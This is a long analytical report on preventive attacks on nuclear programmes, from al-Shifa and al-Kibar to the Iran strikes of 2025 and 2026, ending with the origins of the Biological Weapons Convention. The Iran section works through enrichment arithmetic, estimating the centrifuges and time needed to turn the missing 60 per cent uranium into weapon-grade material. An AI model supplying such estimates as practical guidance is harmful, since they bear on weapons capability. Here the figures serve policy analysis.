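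American officials said at first that they knew of no medicines made at al-Shifa, but the factory supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines. A chemist hired by the factory's owner took new samples and found no EMPTA. In 1999 the United States released the owner's frozen assets rather than defend its claims in court, although several officials continued to defend the attack. Reiter calls the evidence for chemical weapons quite weak and thinks the strike probably made little difference.

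Everyone agreed that Osirak was a reactor and argued about what Iraq would do with it, but at al-Shifa they disagreed about whether any weapons work had taken place. A factory that makes medicine has many of the same tanks, pipes and chemicals as one that makes poison, and a single sample from outside the walls is weak evidence. Inspectors could have tested the equipment inside, but the missiles destroyed it. Sudan asked for a United Nations investigation afterwards, and the United States opposed it.

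### Al-Kibar, 2007

The strike with the best claim to success is Israel's attack on al-Kibar, a reactor in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. North Korea was helping to build it, and Syria had not told the IAEA about it. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President Bush to bomb it, but Bush refused. In his memoirs, which Fuhrmann quotes, Bush wrote that the air force could easily destroy the target but that attacking without warning or an announced justification would "create severe blowback". American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for separating plutonium. Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007, before the reactor had started operating.

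Al-Kibar had no inspectors to catch Syria diverting material and no French engineers to file reports, the protections that make the value of the Osirak raid so doubtful. Syria could not have expected its supplier, North Korea, to object, because North Korea had used a similar reactor to make plutonium for its own bombs. The attack destroyed the reactor, and Syria is not known to have built another.

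The strike also did not start a war, though Israel had reason to fear one. Yadlin, who was head of military intelligence at the time, writes in his INSS article that Syria shared a border with Israel, had missiles and chemical weapons, and was encouraged by what looked like a victory for its ally Hezbollah in 2006. Israel did not claim responsibility, which left President Assad "room for denial" and spared him the need to retaliate. Yadlin says foreign governments were supportive, partly because Syria had hidden the project and North Korea had supplied it. Israel had also told its closest allies in advance.

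It is hard to estimate how long the strike delayed a Syrian bomb. Syria had no known plant to separate the plutonium, so it may have been years from a bomb in 2007, and the civil war that began in 2011 would have disrupted any programme. Yadlin argues that the Islamic State, which later captured the area, could have obtained nuclear material or even a weapon if the reactor had survived. That danger was real in hindsight, but Israel could not have foreseen it, and Assad would probably have fought harder to hold a working reactor than empty desert.

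The strike was less useful as a source of information. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA and others from learning about the plant. Inspectors visited once, in 2008, and found traces of uranium, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. It has been much harder to establish where Syria planned to get the fuel or what it planned to do with the plutonium.

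### Threatening war to enforce the Baruch Plan

Some people in the 1940s proposed using the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to keep the Soviet Union from getting one. General Groves wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would allow no country except a firm ally to make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any that tried. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. He said in a 1959 television interview that he had thought the Baruch Plan generous and had wanted great pressure put on the Soviet Union to accept it. He had also thought that war might be necessary if it kept refusing.

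An ultimatum, unlike Baruch's terms, would have given Stalin a strong reason to accept the plan. But the United States would have had to be ready to fight if he refused. It still had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have advanced into western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender.

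A smaller attack on the Soviet nuclear plants would have required better intelligence than the United States had. Reiter notes that in July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before mid-1951. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month. Even if the ultimatum had worked, international staff would have had to run mines and plants for decades in a country that had signed under threat, and war would have been the only remedy each time it obstructed them.

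Many officials also thought starting such a war would be wrong. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, publicly ruled out preventive war in June 1950, when the Soviet Union already had its own bomb. That September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

### China, 1963 to 1964

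President Kennedy took the idea of attacking China's nuclear programme more seriously. His officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against the plants, or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 he asked his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would take part in or tolerate an attack, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. Fuhrmann attributes this restraint partly to the expected military costs.

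A strike might also have failed. Reiter reports that on the day before China's first test, in October 1964, the CIA thought it was still six to eight months away. American analysts had been looking mainly for plutonium, but the Chinese bomb used highly enriched uranium. If the United States had bombed the suspected plutonium plants, the test could have gone ahead anyway.

Five years later, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities. China already had the bomb. Fuhrmann uses the episode to argue that getting a nuclear weapon does not completely remove the danger of a preventive attack.

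### Kahuta in the 1980s

India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and the winter of 1986 to 1987, possibly with Israeli help. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved one plan but called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared "the international community would condemn us". Another reason was that Pakistan could strike back at India's nuclear plants, some of them near large cities. Pakistani officials did consider attacking those plants in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks bombing Kahuta might well have led to war.

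In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites every January. This reduced the risk of war but left Kahuta running. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistani scientists supplied nuclear knowledge and materials to other states. Of the strikes that were never carried out, one on Kahuta might have prevented the most proliferation. But a war between India and Pakistan could have been worse than the proliferation, and Pakistan might have rebuilt the plant in secret.

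### North Korea, 1994

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. The following year North Korea rejected a more intrusive inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States drew up plans to attack the North Korean nuclear centre at Yongbyon. William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, later wrote that his government was "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

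Planners doubted that they could hit all of North Korea's nuclear programme. The US Air Force had opposed a strike in 1993 because parts of the programme might be hidden. North Korea also tended to bury its facilities deep underground in narrow valleys, where even the best American bunker-busting bomb, the GBU-28, was of limited use.

The larger fear was a general war. A defector who had attended high-level North Korean military meetings put the chance of escalation at about 80 per cent. That was one man's guess, but General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, was also worried. Reiter cites a 1995 estimate that such a war could kill up to 100,000 Americans and cost $100 billion, and many Koreans would have died as well.

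Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994, and the talks that followed produced the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to keep its treaty obligations and readmit inspectors in exchange for energy and economic aid. It later cheated by secretly working on enrichment, and the deal collapsed in 2002. Reiter says some of the deal's defenders argue that North Korea had one or two weapons by then instead of the hundred or so it might have had otherwise. The figure of a hundred assumes that North Korea would have finished the large reactors it was building, so it is probably too high, but the eight-year freeze at Yongbyon still compares well with anything bombing had achieved by then.

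### When do states attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made countries more likely to do so. Some of the cases are little known. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking a South African plant.

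States were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously plan to, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the target's government was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign policies differed sharply. Fuhrmann uses Algeria to illustrate the effect of past conflict. Israel had poor relations with Algeria, which may have wanted a bomb, but it did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. He also notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic target, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India had all considered or built the bomb.

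The result was clearest for violent conflict, where the estimated effect was nearly three times its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to chance. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a public register of replication studies, records that another group got the same figure in 2020 using the original data and code. This confirms the calculation, but not the choice of cases or the statistical model.

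More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. Yet officials gave these reasons for holding back in the cases of India, China and North Korea. The discrepancy may arise because the data group actual strikes with strikes that governments seriously considered, so an attack called off at the last moment for fear of retaliation would count the same as one carried out. Officials may also have cited the risks when they did not feel threatened enough to attack.

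A state's progress towards a bomb may also matter. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a nuclear programme gives rivals both time and a reason to settle old disputes by force before the programme is finished, and their comparison of many countries supports this. But they studied armed conflict in general, most of which did not involve attacks on nuclear plants.

### Do attacks delay a bomb?

*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines whether the attacks in each of the 16 cases increased the time the target needed to get a bomb. It separates peacetime strikes from attacks during an existing war. The peacetime strikes caused some delay, though the effect was "rather modest". The wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed their targets or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

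This verdict is more favourable than that of Reiter, who thinks past strikes have generally failed. The two differ mostly because they treat Osirak differently. There have been very few peacetime strikes, and only two, Osirak and al-Kibar, came without warning and outside any wider conflict with the target. If inspectors would have stopped Iraq without the strike, al-Kibar is the only good example of success.

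The wartime and peacetime strikes that Kreps and Fuhrmann compare also differed in other ways. In 1991 the coalition attacked a programme that Iraq had spent ten years dispersing and hiding, while in 2007 Israel attacked one building that it had photographed. The difference in results may have had little to do with whether a war was already under way.

### Why past successes may mislead

Governments are more likely to strike a nuclear programme when they know where the main plant is, can reach it and expect little retaliation. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on a single important facility. Iraq could hardly hit back, because it was already at war with Iran, shared no border with Israel and had no missiles that could reach Israel. Syria could have gone to war in response, but its reactor was still easy to destroy. The strikes that look successful were therefore largely against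 programmes that a single raid could cripple.

Suppose that ten countries are trying to build a bomb. Five of them each depend on a single plant, and bombing it would delay the country by six years. The other five have scattered their plants, and bombing would delay each country by one year. Their enemies attack four countries in the first group and one in the second. The average delay from these five attacks is five years, but a government that expected the same delay from attacking another scattered programme would gain only one year. Attacking all ten countries would have produced an average delay of three and a half years.

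The bias can also run the other way. Attackers choose the rivals they fear most, and these may be the governments most determined to rebuild. A strike against a less determined government might have worked better, but nobody thought it worth the risk. The cases in which governments held back cannot show which way the bias runs, because no one can observe what an attack on Kahuta or Yongbyon would have done.

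Target states have also learned from the earlier attacks, and both Reiter and Yadlin expect the next target to be harder to strike than the last. Reiter writes that after 1981, governments with secret programmes began to harden their facilities, build duplicates and conceal the locations. Yadlin, who is much more favourable to strikes, argues that a centrifuge programme is easier to disperse, hide and protect than a large reactor, and that air defences keep improving.

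### Does a more advanced programme react worse?

Braut-Hegghammer's brief for the Belfer Center suggests that an attack is more likely to discourage a country at an early stage of its nuclear programme than one that has already invested heavily. A country at an early stage may also struggle to find a new foreign supplier. A state that is still learning to make its own fissile material might give up because of the cost or the fear of another attack, or it might decide that it needs a bomb to prevent further attacks. A state that has already mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and an attack may persuade divided leaders to build a weapon.

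She compares the likely outcomes to a bell curve, which is confusing because she argues that results get steadily worse as the programme advances and are least predictable in the middle. Syria fits her argument well, since it had one foreign-built reactor and did not start again after losing it.

Iraq fits this hypothesis less well. By her account, it had no organised weapons programme in 1981 and depended on France for its reactor, so it should have been one of the easier states to discourage. Yet she also argues that the raid set off a much more determined effort. Iraq might count as a middle case, but the stages have no clear boundaries, and the hypothesis is hard to test if a country can be moved from one stage to another after the event. Saddam's ambitions and his oil money may have mattered more than how far his scientists had got.

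Braut-Hegghammer accepts that a state's security situation also affects how it responds to an attack. She doubts that striking again whenever the target rebuilds can solve the problem, and thinks a strike needs to come with an offer that addresses the target's fears. Her prediction for the most advanced programmes rested on reasoning alone, because before 2025 no one had carried out a targeted attack on a country that could already enrich uranium on a large scale. Her example in 2011 was Iran, where she warned that an attack could bring a bomb closer.

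## What have the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 achieved so far?

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew were operating. By late November 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran had rebuilt them or made a bomb. But inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it a little further.

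Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says its nuclear programme is peaceful. According to Newsday (2025), the IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised bomb programme until 2003. Before Iran's enrichment plants were bombed, other governments tried to hold back enrichment, first by sabotage and then by agreement.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted it. The worm searched for the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke. Meanwhile it showed the operators normal readings, so the failures looked like bad engineering.

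Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around the end of 2009, probably mainly because of the Stuxnet worm. American officials later claimed that the sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. That is hard to reconcile with Iran's output of enriched uranium, which soon recovered and kept growing. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed.

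Even if the delay was short, Stuxnet had advantages over bombing. It killed nobody, and it left the inspectors in place, so the IAEA's cameras recorded workers removing the broken machines.

### The 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran kept its enrichment industry but accepted limits on it, and the other governments lifted sanctions in return.

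For fifteen years Iran would not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use. During that time it would not enrich any uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. For ten years it would enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. Iran also removed the core of a reactor at Khondab, near Arak, and filled the core with concrete. The reactor could have made plutonium for a bomb.

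Inspectors could follow uranium from the mines onwards and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit places a country has not declared. It also accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires a country to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one.

American negotiators judged the agreement by its effect on breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated that the agreement lengthened it from two or three months to at least a year. The extra nine months or so would have given more warning of an attempt, but the actual delay came from Iran keeping to the limits, which it did for more than three years after they took effect in January 2016.

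President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. The IAEA was still reporting at the time that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. By 2023 American officials thought breakout would take less than two weeks.

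The governments still disagree about who wrecked the deal. United Nations records of a Security Council meeting on 10 July 2026 show that the British delegate blamed Iran, citing more than 60 IAEA reports on its nuclear escalation, and that Iran's delegate replied that the American withdrawal was the root cause. The United States did leave the deal first, but that did not force Iran to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what its power reactor needs.

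### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, because since 2019 it had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared places. Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of an IAEA report published by an Iranian news site.

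Israel's stated aim was to remove the threat it believed Iran's nuclear programme and missiles posed to its existence. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The American contribution mattered most at Fordow, because Israel had no bomb that could reach the centrifuge halls there. American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium and stored some of its enriched stock. Iran reported that more than 1,000 of its people died in the twelve-day war, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

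President Trump claimed that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned the Security Council on the day of the American attack that the global non-proliferation regime "could crumble and fall" (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*).

### How long was the delay?

American intelligence agencies disagreed about how far the strikes had set Iran back. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, estimated a delay of only a few months. The director of the CIA then said that several key facilities would take years to rebuild. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put it at many years, while Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months.

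These estimates are partly compatible, because Iran might need years to rebuild the industry it had in early June 2025 but only months to start a small plant with surviving centrifuges. Such a plant would be of little use for making reactor fuel, but it might enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment was also preliminary, and officials who defended the strikes had an obvious interest in a longer estimate.

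| | Main effect | Delay or margin claimed | Inspection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges removed | From almost nothing to two years | Continued |
| 2015 agreement | Cap on enrichment, stocks and centrifuges | Breakout time of at least a year; limits kept until 2019 | Much more thorough |
| June 2025 strikes | Three working enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | From a few months to many years | Lost at the bombed sites |

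The 2015 agreement has the best record of the measures compared here. It limited enrichment for a time in a way that other governments could verify, and inspectors learned more about the programme while it lasted. Its weakness was that it depended on continued consent, which the United States withdrew after a single election. Defenders of the strikes could fairly say that a change of government cannot undo the destruction of a centrifuge hall, though Iran can build another.

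### Inspection between the two wars

The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement.

This was a much greater loss than the restrictions Iran had imposed since 2021. According to Bloomberg's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks. They had lost some of their rights under the 2015 agreement but could still measure Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium.

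Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections could resume. By November, inspectors had checked many of the sites that the June attacks had not hit, according to the IAEA (2025). They still had no access to the bombed sites.

That partial recovery ended on 20 November, when Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. Britain, France and Germany had already used a procedure in the 2015 agreement to bring back United Nations sanctions, and the IAEA's board passed a resolution that day demanding information about the uranium. The bombing therefore explains only part of the loss of access. Iran also used inspections as leverage in the dispute over sanctions and resolutions, although access to damaged sites became an issue only because of the bombing.

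In February 2026 satellite images showed the IAEA regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The agency asked to visit and Iran refused. That month its director general, Rafael Grossi, attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva to advise on verification.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026), so this was more than a raid on nuclear plants. Trump has nevertheless long insisted that the purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

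Satellite images from March and April showed damage at several nuclear sites. According to the IAEA report in Tabnak, an attack on 29 March severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab. On 2 March, before that attack, the IAEA (2026) had found no rise in radiation above the usual background. The IAEA (2026) also reported that a drone strike on 17 May damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed backup power from diesel generators.

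The heaviest fighting died down in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that came closer to dealing with the enriched uranium than any of the bombing had. A final agreement was to settle what happened to the stock, possibly by diluting it inside Iran while IAEA inspectors watched. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum finished. Iran's deputy foreign minister said on 19 July that the United States had stopped carrying out all its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind.

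The claim that the first war obliterated Iran's nuclear programme is hard to reconcile with the second. If Iran had lost any prospect of a bomb in June 2025, there would have been little reason to go to war eight months later to prevent one. Both wars are consistent with the weaker claim that the first attacks wrecked the main plants.

### How much uranium is missing?

The IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to Bloomberg's account of the agency's 13 November 2026 report. These figures are estimates of what Iran had when the bombing began in June 2025, and some of the material may since have been destroyed, buried or moved.

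To compare such amounts, the IAEA uses a unit called a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the unit is 25 kg of uranium-235. The calculation is:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This is the basis for Grossi's statement, which Newsday reported in October 2025, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it chose to. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. The figure assumes that Iran could recover all the uranium, enrich it further without losses, and turn it into working weapons.

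Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is much more than two-thirds of the way to weapon-grade uranium, which is enriched to 90 per cent. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms to reach 60 per cent, and only about four more to reach 90 per cent. By the usual formula for enrichment effort, roughly 98 per cent of the work needed to make weapon-grade uranium had already been done on the missing 60 per cent uranium.

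The remaining enrichment can be done in a small plant. Making one significant quantity at 90 per cent from this stock takes about 125 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. If an IR-6, one of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, does about 5 units a year, 100 of them could do this in about three months, not counting the time to set them up. Iran had about 20,000 centrifuges before the attacks. Destroying nearly all of them would still leave Iran a route to a bomb if 100 working IR-6s and the uranium survived.

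The 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium is a smaller worry in the short term. Most of it is enriched to no more than 5 per cent, so Iran would need a much larger plant to turn it into weapons material.

To build a bomb, Iran would also have to convert the uranium hexafluoride in its storage cylinders into metal. The attacks badly damaged the buildings at Isfahan where it could have done this, and killed scientists with experience of weapons work. Iran might be able to replace both in secret, but these losses could delay a bomb even if the enriched uranium is intact.

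### The plant nobody has inspected

Iran declared another enrichment plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that day, which made the visit impossible. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, which the attackers bombed. But the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

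It is unclear whether the plant had any centrifuges. Inspectors would normally have established this on their first visit and used that record to measure later changes. They have no such record, so even a future inspection may leave doubts about what was there in 2025.

In late November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported unusually fast construction at a fortified site inside a mountain at Behjatabad, 62 km from the Isfahan nuclear site. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026), earth-moving began in December 2025, about six months after the first attacks, and the outer perimeter will enclose about 50 square kilometres. The institute thought the site might be for missiles or other weapons, but could not rule out a nuclear purpose. The construction is a reason to inspect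 the site, but it isn't evidence of a bomb programme, because Iran has built many fortified sites.

### What has anyone actually seen?

Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that remote monitoring had found no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026) also quotes his warning that "nothing replaces access to the facilities". Satellites can show a new road or a crane, but not how many centrifuges are in a tunnel or how enriched the uranium in a cylinder is.

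| | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | The three plants known to be working were destroyed or badly damaged | Iran probably cannot enrich on a large scale |
| 60 per cent uranium | No inspector has verified it since June 2025 | Much of it may still be in the Isfahan tunnels |
| The new Isfahan plant | Iran declared it, and nobody has inspected it | Diplomats place it in the same tunnels |
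| Rebuilding | Satellites show none at the bombed sites | Iran may have stopped, or may be working elsewhere |
| A weapon | Iran has not tested one | It has probably not built one |

In its November report, the IAEA concluded that it could not confirm "no diversion" of declared material. The agency lacked the information to do so, and neither Iran's critics nor its defenders can cite that conclusion as a finding about what Iran did.

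Inspectors have had slightly more access to Iran than some reporting suggests. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) claims that they have visited only once since June 2025, to check the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. They returned to many undamaged sites in 2025, and went to Bushehr twice in the three months before the November 2026 report. But Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026), reporting a statement by four Western governments, confirms that they have worked only at Bushehr since February 2026. Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is a poor place to look for a bomb programme.

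### The case that the strikes worked

A defender of the strikes can point out that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent on a large scale in early June 2025 and, as far as anyone can tell, has not enriched any since. *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (Amiri, 2025) reported that Grossi told the Associated Press that October that Iran did not appear to be enriching actively, but it also reported renewed movement at nuclear sites. A year later Grossi still saw no rebuilding. Iran has now gone seventeen months without a known bomb, which is longer than the delay of a few months in the most pessimistic early assessment.

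This is good evidence that the strikes stopped Iran's open enrichment programme, at least for now, but weaker evidence about whether Iran could still build a bomb. The early assessments estimated how quickly Iran could recover, and Iran may have chosen not to try while American and Israeli aircraft could bomb anything it built. That would still count in favour of force, but the delay would depend on a continuing threat. The policy has also needed continued fighting, so it is some way from settling the matter with one act. In November 2026, American aircraft were still hitting Iranian missile sites, and Bahrain and Kuwait were defending themselves against drones.

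Iran's secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of visible activity. After the strike on Osirak, the CIA saw no weapons programme in Iraq nearly two years after Saddam had set one up. Observers now have better satellites and know where to look in Iran, so they might detect a programme sooner, but seventeen months is not long enough to be sure.

### The case that they failed

The strikes mean Iran would need longer to make weapon-grade uranium, but they also made an attempt harder to detect. In early June 2025 Iran could have made the material very quickly, but inspectors were visiting almost daily and would probably have noticed within days. Iran would now have to recover its uranium and set up centrifuges in secret, but it might finish before anyone knew it had started. Which situation is worse depends mainly on whether other governments would have acted on a warning, and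 Israel's willingness to attack without one suggests that they would have.

Inspections have also become harder to restore because Iran can now argue that they help its enemies choose targets. In November its mission in Vienna complained that it had received no assurance that information given to inspectors would not be used in future military operations. By then the United States had also offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran had claimed that this could tempt IAEA staff to spy. In response, Grossi had promised Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

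Iran has an interest in exaggerating these fears, and there is no public evidence that declaring the Isfahan plant led to the bombing of the tunnels. Still, this is an unusually clear example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. An enemy began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after Iran declared the plant, and any government in that position would think harder before making another declaration.

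Pressure from the IAEA board has not ended the deadlock over inspections. On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. At the board's November meeting, Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran received credible guarantees against new ones. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

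Western governments and Iran disagree about which step should come first, much as Baruch and Gromyko did in 1946. The Western governments want to know where the uranium is before they offer Iran security, and Iran wants the security first. Grossi has suggested gradual technical steps and a return to the Cairo agreement, which seems the most practical proposal. Iran's deputy foreign minister has ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. Trump suggested on 12 November that the United States might not need a deal.

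### Does Iran want a bomb more than before?

Iran's intentions may matter more than the number of centrifuges that survived, but there is little direct evidence about them. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme suspended in 2003. Israel claimed that Iran was secretly moving towards a weapon. If the American judgement was right, the strikes of June 2025 removed an option that Iran was holding in reserve, and nobody can say how many years they delayed a bomb, since Khamenei had not ordered one.

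Iran is also the first real test of Braut-Hegghammer's suggestion that an attack on an advanced programme is likely to strengthen the case for a bomb. Some of the evidence fits this suggestion. Iran has been attacked twice while it had no nuclear deterrent, and the man who, on the American account, was holding back the decision to build a bomb died in the second war. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported that on 29 November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, refused inspections while the threats continued and said Iran had built its underground sites because of the danger of attack.

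But Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it still admits inspectors to Bushehr. In June 2026 its president also signed a memorandum that could have led to the dilution of the uranium, an odd step if the government had firmly decided to build a bomb. He may have been trying to delay, or he may have thought the uranium was more useful for bargaining. The memorandum lasted three weeks, which was too short to show which explanation was right.

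## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and why did states agree to it without inspections?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids governments to make or stockpile germ weapons but lets them keep their laboratories. Governments accepted it without inspections largely because the United States had already given up its own germ weapons and doubted they were of much use. American officials also believed that inspectors could not find a hidden programme without intruding far more than any government would allow.

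### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments promised not to use poison gas or germs in war. But the protocol prohibited only use, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, so a government could still develop and store germ weapons. Many of the governments that joined also reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used such weapons first, which gave them a reason to keep a stock.

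The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it for fifty years. During the Second World War it prepared a plant in Indiana to make biological weapons, though the war ended before production began. Another plant, at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, operated from 1954 to 1969. In the 1950s the American programme developed a cluster bomb that held 536 small anthrax bombs, for possible attacks on Soviet cities.

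A ban on possession is harder to define than a ban on use, because a plant that can make biological weapons can also make ordinary products. The drug company Pfizer, for example, later took over the Indiana plant and made animal feed and veterinary antibiotics there. Outlawing such plants would have outlawed much of the drug industry, so the negotiators had to define the ban another way.

### Nixon's decision

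On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

The decision followed a review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had requested that spring. The *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* (Office of the Historian) found "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical or biological weapons. Laird disliked the usual term "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped two separate programmes together. At a meeting on 30 October, officials asked for a new version of the review that treated the two separately and included a decision on a British draft treaty, according to minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019). This separation allowed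 Nixon to give up biological weapons without deciding what to do about chemical ones.

The United States gave up biological weapons partly because their military value was doubtful. Germs take days to make people ill, and the wind can carry them the wrong way. The review found that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon saying that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

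American officials also feared that weaker, hostile countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb" to offset the American nuclear arsenal. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the germ weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker considers this a plausible motive for the United States to give up its own. Doing so could suggest to those countries that germ weapons were not worth having. Tucker calls that message misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale.

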